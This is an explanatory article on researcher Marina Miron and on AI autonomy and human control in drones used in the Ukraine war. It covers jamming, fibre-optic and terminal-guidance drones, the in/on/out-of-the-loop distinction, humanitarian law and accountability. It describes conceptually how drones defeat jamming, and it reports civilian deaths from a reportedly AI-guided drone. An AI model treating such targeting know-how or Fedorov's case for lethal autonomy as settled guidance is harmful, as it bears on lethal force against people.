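# Marina Miron on AI, Autonomy and Human Control in the Drones of the Ukraine War

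## Who is Marina Miron, and what does "human in the loop" mean for a drone?

Marina Miron is a researcher at King's College London who studies military technology, mainly Russian, including artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed systems such as drones. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drew much more attention to this field. Both armies now fly large numbers of small, cheap drones, and both have fitted some of them with software that can find or follow a target. In *Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict*, a University of Copenhagen study, Renic and Christensen (2024) concluded that drones had moved from the edge to the centre of war between states, and that the war in Ukraine was speeding up work on drones that act by themselves. How much a person still decides when such a drone attacks is a question of law, ethics and engineering, and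 the answer differs from one drone to the next.

### Miron's career and public record

Miron studied strategy before she turned to drones. She finished her doctorate in February 2019 at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, with a thesis on counterinsurgency campaigns in Peru, Turkey and Sri Lanka. Her King's College London profile describes her as fluent in Russian and nearly fluent in Ukrainian, the languages of much of the evidence in her field. She has taught short courses at military colleges, including the NATO School in Oberammergau, and has worked on several projects that the UK Ministry of Defence commissioned. She studies the Russian and Ukrainian armed forces mainly to work out what NATO's militaries should learn from them.

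Her link to military ethics is David Whetham, the director of the King's Centre for Military Ethics. In March 2021 the two won a public grant for a six-month project on drones, as King's College London announced in *Defence Studies Academics to research the ethical use of drones* (2021). The project was about whether the public would trust drones used for surveillance in emergencies, and did not involve weapons. Whetham also co-wrote her journal article *Public Drone Perception* (2023).

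Sources differ on her exact post. The 2021 announcement calls her a post-doctoral researcher. An undated biography, The National Interest's *Marina Miron*, describes her as a post-doctoral researcher in War Studies and an honorary researcher at the Centre for Military Ethics and in Defence Studies. Another undated biography, from the conference organiser CYBERSEC Forum, describes her as an honorary research fellow in Defence Studies and a member of the Centre. Her King's profile lists publications up to October 2025 but gives no job title, so "researcher at King's College London" is the safest description.

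That list has fourteen items: a two-part study of Russian space weapons, four book chapters, five journal articles and four pieces for the general press. Miron wrote seven with Rod Thornton, a King's colleague, and only two alone. The two are a short article on winter warfare from November 2023 and *Integration of Military AI in Russia* (2025), a chapter of about forty pages in a volume from the National Assembly Futures Institute in Seoul. The chapter is the item closest to AI in drones. Journalists also ask her for comment on the war.

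Of these sources, the Seoul chapter is the best evidence of what Miron herself thinks, because she wrote it alone and had the space to define her terms and give her sources. But it is about Russia, so it can't be taken as her view on Ukrainian drones. A chapter written with Thornton, such as their 2025 study *Mass versus Technology*, presents an argument they both endorse but doesn't show who contributed which part. Her journal articles are peer-reviewed, but they deal with cyber operations, deterrence, human augmentation and public attitudes to drones, and none has a title about weapons that choose their own targets.

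Press remarks are the most up to date and the easiest to misread. A reporter may talk to an expert for twenty minutes and print one sentence, usually without the qualifications. An invented quote such as "AI lets the drone hit its target without an operator" could equally describe a drone whose pilot picked out a truck ten seconds before the radio link failed or one that found the truck with nobody watching. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of how the drones work.

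### Piloted drones, jamming and the ways round it

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small drone that a pilot flies by watching its live camera feed. *From An Engineering Perspective*, an article on small drones in warfare, lists its parts as a frame, motors, propellers, a battery, a flight control unit, a camera and a remote control. An attack drone also carries an explosive charge. One radio link sends the camera picture to the pilot's goggles or screen, and another sends the pilot's stick movements back to the drone. The flight control unit turns those movements into motor speeds and keeps the drone steady between them. Even the simplest FPV drone is therefore partly automated, because the pilot only decides where it goes while the electronics keep it in the air.

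A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses for its radio link or satellite navigation, so the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. If the command link is jammed, the drone stops responding, and if the video link is jammed, the pilot can no longer see where it is flying. Robert Tollast of RUSI, a London defence institute, points out that radio control also needs a fairly clear line between the antennas, so hills and buildings can have much the same effect. Both problems tend to occur together in an attack, because the drone descends to where obstacles can block its signal as it approaches a vehicle that may have a jammer on its roof.

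Jammers have limits too, as George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, explained in a 2026 France 24 report that Modern Ghana republished as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. No jammer covers every frequency at once, each has a limited range, and crews have to recharge them. So a pilot can sometimes get through on a frequency the enemy isn't jamming, but the enemy can retune. More lasting solutions do without the radio link, either for the whole flight or for the end of it.

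One of those answers is the fibre-optic drone, which unspools a thin glass thread behind it as it flies. Commands and pictures travel along the thread as light, so radio jamming cannot disrupt them. Forces News' *Are Ukrainian and Russian electronic jamming-resistant drones unstoppable?* adds that the pilot gets a much clearer picture. Russia introduced these drones in 2024 and Ukraine soon copied them, according to an International Policy Digest interview with Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology. Sutea, an open-source intelligence specialist writing for the Atlantic Council, says they began as an experiment in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukrainian troops entered that year, and now considers them a lasting addition to radio-controlled drones.

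The cables have grown quickly. The Moscow Times (2025) reported lengths of 10 to 20 kilometres in July 2025, and by the following April Tollast reported some of 50 kilometres in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). Volodymyr Makhitko, chief engineer of the drone maker Technohawk, told The Moscow Times that the cable makes a drone undetectable. A drone that sends no radio signal does escape radio detectors, but soldiers can still see it, hear it and shoot at it. The cable can also tangle or snap, and Tollast says that units often send two or three drones on a mission partly for that reason. Most Russian drones still flew by radio in one sector near Kharkiv, where a Ukrainian platoon commander told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, that fibre-optic drones made up 20 to 30 per cent of Russian sorties. He said that other sectors differed.

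The fibre cable keeps a human pilot in control of the drone right up to impact. At least within the cable's length, an army can therefore counter jamming without autonomy, though people often present autonomy as something that jamming forces on it. But fibre doesn't reduce the need for pilots, which is another reason armies want software. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, lists less reliance on human operators among the things both sides hope to gain from AI drones, along with a way past jamming and better target identification.

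The software solution is to put a small computer on the drone and feed it the camera picture. Machine vision, meaning software that finds, classifies or follows objects in an image, then does some of the pilot's work. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target on the screen. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, finds the same patch in the next frame, measures how far it has drifted from the centre of the picture and sends a steering correction to the flight control unit. It repeats this until the drone hits. This is called terminal guidance, which means that software on the drone steers the last stretch of the flight after a person has chosen the target. It needs no radio link or satellite signal, and it is cheap. *Ukrainian AI module for FPVs costs up to $100* (2025), a headline on the Ukrainian news site liga.net, cites the French newspaper Le Monde for that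 price.

Recognising a target is harder than following one. The software has to learn from many example images what a truck or an armoured vehicle looks like, and it can then flag one that nobody has pointed out. A drone can follow targets without being able to recognise them, and a drone that does both can still leave the decision to attack to a person. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for larger fixed-wing drones.

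### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or is in a position to stop it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. "Selects" here means only that the software picks one detection over another by a rule its makers gave it.

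A weapon with no human in or on the loop fits that definition. So does one with a human on the loop, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. Supervision works only while the supervisor has a picture to look at, a way to send the order to stop and enough time to send it. Jamming can take away the first two in mid-flight. The drone then carries on with its supervisor out of the loop, unless its makers have programmed it to break off.

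A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack behaves differently under jamming. If the link fails before the pilot has approved a target, the drone may not attack, but if it fails afterwards, the drone may finish the attack, and the human was still in the loop. A headline on Euromaidan Press' *autonomous weapons* page describes this arrangement at Ukraine's new military AI centre, with software steering drones onto the target in the final seconds and humans still pulling the trigger. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by CSIS, another Washington think tank, similarly describes a country that has made real progress in partial autonomy but for which fully autonomous warfare is still an aspiration and human oversight is still critical in decisions to attack.

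These terms don't measure how good the human's decision is. Tollast made his remarks about fibre-optic drones while discussing the "human safari", the Russian practice of hunting civilians with drones in Ukrainian towns. A fibre-optic drone used in this way has a human in the loop throughout.

The labels are also coarse, because they describe a whole weapon even though an attack has several steps. Renic and Christensen urge the Danish government to spell out the precise threshold between unproblematic and problematic autonomy in law, which requires first knowing which step the software has taken over.

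### One strike on a truck

On 16 April 2026 the Azov Brigade, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, posted a video of a drone hitting a Russian truck. A red square on the screen marks the target. The drone was a Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. It is a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan, costs about $6,000, carries a 4.5-kilogram payload and can fly more than 100 kilometres.

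Suppose first that an ordinary FPV drone with terminal guidance had made this strike. The pilot searches by flying the drone along the road and watching the picture. The pilot also identifies the target, seeing a truck and judging that it belongs to the Russian army. Software may draw a box around the truck, but the pilot still makes the judgement. The pilot then chooses this truck over anything else in view and locks the software onto it. The machine handles the approach, steering by the image even if a jammer on the truck cuts the link. Detonation is usually automatic too, since a fuse fires on impact. Although the machine handles the last two steps alone, a person chose the target and approved the attack. By the definitions above, there is a human in the loop, and the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

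Even so, the last moment at which a person can call off the attack has changed. At the Hornet's top reported speed of 200 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 55 metres every second, so a lock at 500 metres leaves nine seconds to impact. If the link has gone and a civilian car pulls up beside the truck in that time, nobody can intervene, whereas a pilot using a fibre-optic cable could still steer the drone away.

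The Hornet is a less certain case. Barros says that its guidance lets it "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory, and that it can recognise a truck or an armoured vehicle with no connection to the pilot. If he is right, the drone can identify and choose a target as well as approach it, and a Hornet that attacks this way is an autonomous weapon. Trench Art makes the more modest claim that the software recognises military targets and can steer the drone to a hit after the operator loses contact. That would also fit a drone whose operator had already chosen the truck. In its own posts, Azov describes pilots patrolling the roads. Russian volunteers who took apart a downed Hornet found processors able to handle images from several cameras, which makes onboard recognition plausible but does not show who gives the order to attack.

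Barros himself adds that the precise role of AI in the drone remains unclear. The red square would look the same whether a pilot had confirmed the target, had declined to veto it, or had not been connected. Perennial Autonomy would not comment to France 24 on how the Hornet is piloted, and the Ukrainian army did not answer the broadcaster's questions.

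## What does Miron say AI does in Ukrainian and Russian drones, and does the evidence agree?

Miron's available statements on AI in drones are few, and they concern Russia. A handful of searches of the English and German press found no quotation from her on the subject, but that is too few searches to conclude that she has never given one. The closest text is a chapter on how the Russian military adapted in Ukraine, which she wrote with Thornton for *Russia's war against Ukraine* (2024), a Finnish National Defence University volume edited by Forsström. They mention AI only twice, both times as something Russian planners hope for, and don't discuss terminal guidance or AI in Ukrainian drones.

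The chapter's newest references date from early February 2024, so it is also old by the standards of this war. In her 2025 chapters on Russian military AI and on mass versus technology, Miron may have revised the argument she and Thornton made in 2024.

Miron and Thornton's claim is still worth testing because it places the value of AI somewhere unexpected, in what happens between a drone spotting a target and somebody firing at it. Most reporting on AI drones is about whether the drone can find and hit something without its pilot.

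### The route from drone to gun

The Russian name for this arrangement is the reconnaissance-fire complex, an idea from Soviet times. A drone, a radar or an observer finds a target and sends its position to a fire-control centre, which passes it on to an artillery unit. The complex is meant to shorten the delay between finding a target and firing at it, because a Ukrainian gun crew has good reason to move soon after it fires.

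Miron and Thornton trace the modern effort to Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, when its army found it lacked drones. Afterwards the army tried to rely less on massed firepower and more on precise strikes. Valerii Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, wanted a single system to link reconnaissance, weapons and command. Russian planners expected that AI would eventually play a significant part in this system and remove the delay caused by human decisions.

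This is a Russian ambition that the chapter reports, though it could easily be read as Miron's own forecast. The chapter's wording is "it is perceived", and the footnote cites a Russian article that the chapter also uses as the source for a remark by Vladimir Putin about the need to detect targets quickly. The authors don't say whether they expect the ambition to succeed or whether that would be a good thing.

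Their account of the invasion gives some reason for doubt. Russia already had a portable device called Strelets, which linked scouts, commanders and guns, but in 2022 some sets reportedly stayed in their boxes because few soldiers knew how to use them. Drones for reconnaissance and targeting were also scarce. The army did better once the front stabilised late that year. Orlan-30 drones directed laser-guided shells onto their targets, which mattered more because many forward observers were reportedly refusing to take up their positions. Ukrainian rocket strikes had forced Russia to scatter its ammunition dumps, which left the guns short of shells, so they had to rely more on accuracy than on volume. By then trained crews were also using Strelets, which helped guns that had spread out for safety keep firing accurately.

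Miron and Thornton describe no role for AI in any of these improvements. In their account, more drones, better shells and people who knew the equipment were enough to cut the delay markedly. They add that the complex had not become fully automatic and that humans were "still in the Russian loop".

"Loop" here means the whole chain from sensor to gun. The source for the phrase is a RUSI article of August 2023 about Russian artillery, which supports the claim that people still made decisions in that chain. For a single weapon, "human in the loop" means that a person approves every attack, and the article can't show that this was true of every Russian drone.

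The difference matters in the chapter's own drone examples. In late 2022 Russia began to pair the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone that flies as high as five kilometres, with the Lancet, an attack drone that circles until it receives a target. The Orlan-10 finds a target and the Lancet attacks it. An officer could confirm each target, or software could pass targets directly to the Lancet, and Miron and Thornton don't specify which.

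Their other example is the small commercial drone, which Russian troops bought in large numbers after losing too many bigger, more expensive models to air defences. Soldiers first used it to look for targets and later to drop small munitions on them. With these drones, the authors write, the time from sensor to shooter was "practically zero". This rather weakens the case for using AI to speed up decisions. If one pilot watches the picture and releases the weapon, there is no fire-control centre to wait for, and the only human delay is that pilot's own hesitation.

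Later evidence supports their emphasis on the link between drones and guns. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that uncrewed systems conduct up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions. It also finds that Russian work on command systems has shifted towards software that manages drones and connects them to artillery. One such package, Glaz/Groza, is one of several tools that give soldiers a picture of the battlefield, automate fire correction and connect drone operators directly to firing units.

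The CSIS study of Russian command, however, describes a different route to this result from the one Gerasimov planned. Civilian engineers and volunteers did much of the work, and controlling drones in real time has been more useful to the army than integrating the entire command system. Software that connects an operator directly to a gun crew removes the people between them, but the operator and the crew remain. So the delay has been falling because of better integration, as Miron and Thornton said, and there is much less evidence of AI playing the part that Russian planners reserved for it.

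Russia is certainly trying to fill it. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russian developers mostly don't train large models from scratch. They adapt models with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for government and military use, including the Western Llama and Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Official plans also call for 130,000 large drones a year and, by 2030, 15,500 new AI graduates annually. Russia could meet all these industrial targets with an officer still approving each strike.

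Ukraine wants faster decisions too. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry set up in March 2026, told AP (2026) that "we need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making" and called AI a matter of survival. He said it was already helping Ukraine to hold territory at less risk to its soldiers. CSIS likewise says the purpose of Ukraine's work on AI-driven systems is to reduce soldiers' direct involvement. Ukraine has a stronger motive to do this than Russia, because its army is smaller and it can less easily replace the people it loses. However, Tsvok is a Ukrainian official arguing for Ukrainian AI, and nothing in Miron's 2024 chapter shows that she shares his view.

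### Jamming and the end of the flight

The chapter is more useful on electronic warfare, the contest over radio and navigation signals. Miron and Thornton considered it perhaps the only military technology in which Russia could be seen as ahead of NATO. They expected each side in future wars to keep jamming the other and finding ways around the other's jamming. Terminal guidance closely fits this pattern, though they didn't name it as one of those ways, and the Russian equipment they list helps to explain why Ukrainian pilots wanted it.

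In the autumn of 2023 Russia introduced Volnorez, a small vehicle-mounted jammer that protects against FPV drones within 250 metres. Another vehicle jammer, Sanya, soon followed, with a claimed range of one kilometre. The chapter takes both figures from Russian sources, which had an interest in making the equipment look good. If the figures are right, the pilot of an FPV drone approaching at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second, would lose control for the last nine seconds against Volnorez and the last 36 against Sanya.

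Terminal guidance covers that gap, but only if the pilot has marked the target before the link fails. If the jammer has a longer reach, the pilot has to mark the target from farther away, where it looks smaller. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, the picture spans two kilometres of ground at a distance of one kilometre, and a tank seven metres long takes up four or five pixels. At 250 metres, the tank takes up about 18. A narrower field of view would make the tank look larger, but the pilot would see less of the ground while searching. A stronger jammer can therefore make terminal guidance worse without affecting the software.

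Russia faced a similar problem, and the chapter describes a different solution. Kometa-M, in use since January 2023, protects the satellite navigation of Russian drones and glide bombs so well that jamming it is, in theory, impossible. This helps a weapon flying to fixed coordinates, but it does much less for a pilot chasing a truck, who needs live video and a way to steer the drone.

Another Russian system, Sapphir, can help to locate the ground station from which a pilot controls a drone, so that Russian forces can fire at it. Unlike jamming, this threatens the crew. Terminal guidance does little to protect them, because the pilot has already been transmitting for most of the flight. Only a drone that needs no radio contact from the start, because it trails a fibre-optic cable or navigates by itself, would remove this danger.

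The best-documented case of terminal guidance in use comes from a Ukrainian pilot with the callsign Mex. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), he described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. According to the article's summary, jamming forces pilots to rely on AI to "seek out" targets, which sounds as if the software finds them. Mex's own words are better evidence, and he described help with hitting a target he was already attacking, which suggests that a person chose the tank.

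Reuters' reporting supports the idea that software can rescue an attack that would otherwise fail, but provides much less evidence of how often this happens. Pilots remember their successes, and one long-range hit could be typical or a lucky exception. An army needs to know what share of drones hit with and without the software, against similar targets under similar jamming. If that share is p, a unit needs on average 1/p drones for each hit. Raising it from 40 to 60 per cent, to use invented figures, would reduce the drones needed per hit from 2.5 to about 1.7. At that rate, even a modest improvement would pay for a cheap guidance module many times over, but it has to be measured across hundreds of flights.

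Other Ukrainians were less impressed. Bohdan, a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in September 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". He said it coped badly with moving targets, such as a vehicle driving over uneven ground. This would be expected of software that works by repeatedly finding the same patch of image, because a truck's appearance keeps changing as it bounces, turns and throws up dust, and the drone is moving too. Bohdan expected fibre-optic drones to become more common over the following year.

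Both pilots could be right. Mex's tank may have been standing still, or his unit may have had a better system, since many companies were developing them. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee who now runs the company A19Lab, told Euromaidan Press that the industry had mostly focused on "last mile targeting".

That choice has a technical reason. Stepanenko distinguishes between narrow machine-learning tasks and the broader AI that a fully independent drone would need. Terminal guidance, locking onto a target and navigating without GPS can be narrow tasks. They are predictable, and software trained for one of them needs relatively little memory or processing power, so it can run on a cheap drone. She warns that public discussion often calls all of it "AI", although some of these tasks may also need more advanced methods. By her account, both armies were adding limited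 functions to new drones while working towards something more ambitious.

Miron and Thornton's cycle of action and reaction fits this evidence better than the Russian hope that AI would take over decisions. The software that spread among pilots solved a problem that jamming had created. It automated the end of the flight but mostly not the choice of target. The chapter understandably doesn't mention this software, since Trench Art dates its large-scale use to the year after Miron and Thornton finished writing.

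### Evidence of full autonomy

It is harder to tell whether either army has gone further, partly because people use "autonomy" to mean quite different things. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer of AI drones in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Jack said that existing autonomy was at the level of tasks: automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and locking on by machine vision. He called this "practical battlefield autonomy" but said it was not at the level of a "killer robot".

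Jack's list doesn't include choosing a target. This is hard to reconcile with Barros's account of the Hornet, because the Azov Brigade, which flies it, is part of the National Guard, as is Jack's unit. One of them may be wrong, or Jack may have been speaking before the Hornet arrived. As a programmer, Jack should know what his own unit's software does, but he may not know what an American company has put into another brigade's drone.

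Tsvok told AP in April 2026 that full integration of AI across the battlefield might still be several years away. His estimate is about how widely AI has spread, so it neither supports nor contradicts Barros. An army could field a few autonomous weapons long before AI reached all its units, or put AI into every headquarters without letting any drone pick a target.

In the most serious case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), published on the technology site Gizmodo, summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded. It relied on Nvidia technology, and several experts told the newspaper that the system was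 experimental. Yildirim writes that this could be the first reported case in the war of a completely AI-driven system killing civilians.

If that is right, Russia has gone well beyond terminal guidance, but the software may not have chosen the tanks. Someone could have loaded the position of the petrol station before launch, perhaps with a picture of the tanks, and left the drone to fly there and recognise them. In that case a person chose the target, even though nobody was steering. Or the crew could have sent the drone to a general area, programmed to attack anything that looked like a fuel tank. The software would then have picked these particular tanks, and the drone would have been an autonomous weapon. Both flights would look much the same from the ground, and the same Nvidia processor could handle either.

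The three people died where the drone hit a wall, short of the propane tanks, so the account doesn't show that software selected civilians as its target. The immediate cause seems to have been a failure of navigation or obstacle avoidance, though somebody had also decided to send an explosive drone into a city. The explosion might have been far worse if the drone had reached the tanks.

Miron and Thornton's chapter appeared two years before the strike, so it can't be read as her comment on it. Its description of humans "still in the Russian loop" concerned artillery in 2023 and doesn't conflict with the Zaporizhzhia reports. To find out who or what chose the tanks, investigators would need mission data showing whether the drone carried the coordinates of one petrol station or a list of things to look for, and whether anyone could have called it back.

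## What does Miron say about human control, law and the spread of autonomous weapons?

Brief searches in English, German and Spanish found no statement by Miron on whether a person should approve each attack, who should be held responsible for a wrongful death, or whether the war is spreading autonomous weapons. The closest is her research on military ethics, which deals with what armed forces may do to their own soldiers. It therefore shows which questions she thinks an army should ask about a new technology, but not how she would answer them for a drone.

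### Accountability in her ethics research

Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, studied the use of science or technology to push a person's physical or mental performance beyond its normal limits. The team had earlier proposed nine ethical principles for armed forces that want to do this. An augmentation should be necessary, comply with international law, respect the soldier's dignity and privacy, and require informed consent. The force should also treat people equitably, be open and accountable, keep the practice under review and consider the effects on wider society. The team then used nine focus groups and a web survey of 43 serving military personnel to find out how important and appropriate people considered each principle for developing, adopting and introducing such technology.

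Based on the answers, the team suggested several refinements to the principles and considered how the principles could work together at different stages of a technology's life. Even a random sample of 43 respondents would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the study is better evidence of how some soldiers reason about these principles than of what soldiers in general think.

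Some of this also applies to drones, where accountability and legal review would begin while engineers were still building the weapon. Informed consent doesn't apply, because a soldier can at least in principle refuse an implant, while the people a drone attacks have no such choice. Unlike a drone, an augmented soldier can also still stand trial.

The nine principles are a joint recommendation about augmentation, and reading them as a demand for human approval of every drone strike would overstate them. Miron's most relevant forecast, made with Thornton in 2024, is that armies will keep jamming each other and finding ways around the jamming. That forecast is consistent with either opposing or supporting autonomous weapons.

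In a paper summarised in the journal editorial *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, Dean asks how far developers of lethal autonomous weapons should respect public attitudes, which are often very sceptical. Miron's 2023 article on public perception of drones does little to answer that question, because her project with Whetham concerned trust in surveillance drones during emergencies.

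### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets duties for the people who plan and carry out attacks, however sophisticated their weapons are. Three of those duties become harder to meet when software picks the target.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objects. They must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. CSIS opens its study of Ukrainian autonomy by quoting a captured Russian who said he saw only drones until he surrendered. A pilot watching live video can recognise raised hands, but software that has learned only what a soldier looks like will still classify a surrendering man as a soldier.

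Accuracy figures can mislead because the number of wrong targets also depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Suppose software classifies 99 in 100 vehicles correctly. On a stretch of front where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it will flag about 891 military vehicles and one civilian one. On a road farther back, where only ten in 1,000 are military, the same software will flag about ten of each, so half its targets will be civilian.

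In France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026), Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics and defence technologies, responded to a Ukrainian defence industry figure's account of a test, in about 2024, of cruder drones set to destroy anything in a given area. She said such systems "are fully indiscriminate". A commander could in principle use them lawfully by choosing an area with only enemy soldiers in it, but he would have to be sure that no civilians had stayed behind, and the drones still couldn't spare a man trying to surrender.

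Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. A typical detector produces a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.93". Neither indicates the military value of hitting the truck, which depends on whether it is carrying shells to a battery or returning empty. A commander can judge that value in advance for all trucks on a certain road, but the judgement goes out of date. Even at its top reported speed, a Hornet needs half an hour to fly 100 kilometres, and a market may have opened by the time it arrives.

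Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing the method of attack that endangers civilians least, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. A drone without a radio link can only call off an attack if its makers have programmed it to turn away, for example when its confidence score drops or a person walks into view. But the duty to choose the safest method can also favour software guidance. A jammed FPV drone without it may come down on a house, whereas one with terminal guidance would have hit the truck its pilot chose.

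### Who answers for a wrongful death

If a drone pilot attacks a bread van and kills its driver, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and whether the attack was reasonable. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists four candidates for responsibility when software chooses the target: the engineers who developed the AI, the company that made the system, the commander who deployed it and the state that authorised its use. According to the same article, commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they employ.

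It is less clear what the commander would be guilty of. War crimes generally require some intent or knowledge. The commander may have relied on test results, the manufacturer may have tested the drone on tanks in open fields, and the engineers may not have known that anyone would fly it over a town. Each of them could have acted fairly sensibly and the drone would still have killed the driver. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The editorial on military AI describes a proposal by Taylor Smith to treat responsibility for such outcomes as collective. That seems a good reason to compensate the family or withdraw the weapon, but a poor one for sending anyone to prison.

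There is a good case that the gap is smaller than it looks. Fleming (2025) points out in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* that armies and navies have used weapons that find their own targets for more than 80 years. The American Mark 24 "Fido" torpedo, which entered combat in 1943, used microphones to follow the sound of German submarines. Its crews were responsible for deciding where and when to release it, and a commander who launches an autonomous drone makes the same kind of decision. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a processor picked the target.

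That argument is strongest when the commander can predict what the weapon will encounter. A drone over a road can encounter far more besides its target than a torpedo released over a submarine. And a state's responsibility does little for a victim's family if no court can enforce it, which may be the case for the relatives of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia.

### Bondar, the Cipher Brief and Fedorov on human approval

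Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and formerly advised the Ukrainian government, gives a practical reason for keeping people involved. She told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that Ukraine doesn't put ethical questions first and has no regulation limiting military AI. A white paper from the digital ministry sets out a vision but has no legal force. She said experience has made units cautious. Software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, and although nobody died, the mistake convinced the military that it couldn't delegate such decisions.

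By her account, a drone can carry one chip with a model for recognising targets and another for flying by itself, and together they could conduct an attack from start to finish. Units don't allow this because there are too many false positives. Bondar describes the human's part in two different ways. At one point she says a person must be able to step in and stop a strike (a human on the loop), and at another she says a person gives the final confirmation (a human in the loop).

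A safety rule of this kind has an advantage over an ethical one because soldiers have a strong reason to enforce it themselves. Euromaidan Press reports the same worry about friendly fire among Russians as well as Ukrainians. But the rule protects civilians only incidentally. The safety argument for human approval is weakest far behind enemy lines, where there are no friendly soldiers to hit and civilians are likely to outnumber soldiers. Barros's account of a Hornet that chooses targets once it is over Russian-held territory would fit this reasoning. The rule may also lapse as the software improves, since the units told Bondar they didn't trust the technology "yet".

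The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* points to a different problem: a person may approve every attack without really deciding anything. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that finds targets in drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which ones warrant scarce ammunition. The article raises the question of when exhausted staff start rubber-stamping the targets.

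Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds. A single reviewer couldn't cope with that, but 30 reviewers on duty at all times would have 25 minutes for each target, so we can't judge the danger from this figure without knowing how many people check the targets. Ammunition also limits how many of these targets an army can attack. An FPV pilot with one drone and one truck on the screen doesn't have this problem. Rushed review is a real danger, but it is greatest in headquarters, where software sends many targets to a few people.

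The article recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign. This is sensible, but a high rate is not conclusive, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if the software were right 99 per cent of the time. A better check would be to add known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

The Cipher Brief article doesn't call for human approval in every case. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and the article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. This is probably the easiest case for autonomy, since the target has nobody on board. This example gives much less support for letting a drone choose among vehicles on a road.

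Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister since January 2026, would go further. He wants machines to do as much of the fighting as possible and expects some of them eventually to make lethal decisions. He told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times interview, that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that had them. The losses among his own troops are a serious argument for his position. According to the Cipher Brief, one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week.

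But an army can move operators off the battlefield and still have them make the decisions. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. Fedorov's own near-term goal is for pilots to fly drones from anywhere in the country. Autonomy adds most where jamming or distance breaks the operator's link to the machine, so the case for it is narrower than the one Fedorov makes.

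The nuclear comparison is weaker still. Nuclear weapons deter because using them would be catastrophic, so no state has used one in war since 1945. Russia and Ukraine use attack drones every day, some costing as little as $400, and neither has stopped fighting. Fedorov may only mean that a country with good autonomous defences would be hard to conquer. If so, air defence would be a better comparison, and Octopus would be a better example than a drone that hunts trucks.

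Fedorov also told Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides explained that the technology mostly identifies equipment, not soldiers. This is some reassurance, but an attack on a truck can still kill its driver, who may be a civilian. Bondar's example of a misidentified soldier also shows that at least some of the software was already classifying people. Some Ukrainian commanders object for a different reason. They think a rapid move to unmanned fighting ignores what is happening in the trenches.

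### Is the war spreading autonomous weapons?

Miron hasn't commented on the spread of these weapons, as far as the searches show, but her research on NATO is relevant to it. According to her King's College London profile, her latest research also covers how NATO can adapt and strengthen its deterrence. Such research is one way a war changes armies that aren't fighting in it. But it needn't push them towards autonomy. A NATO planner who read her 2024 chapter with Thornton could reasonably decide to buy more drones and train the crews better.

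In March 2026, Ukraine also opened an online portal that gives allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, Ritters (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*. The collection grows by more than five terabytes a day. Kyiv wants its allies to use the footage to build better autonomous weapons and, in return, to supply AI tools for Ukraine's front line.

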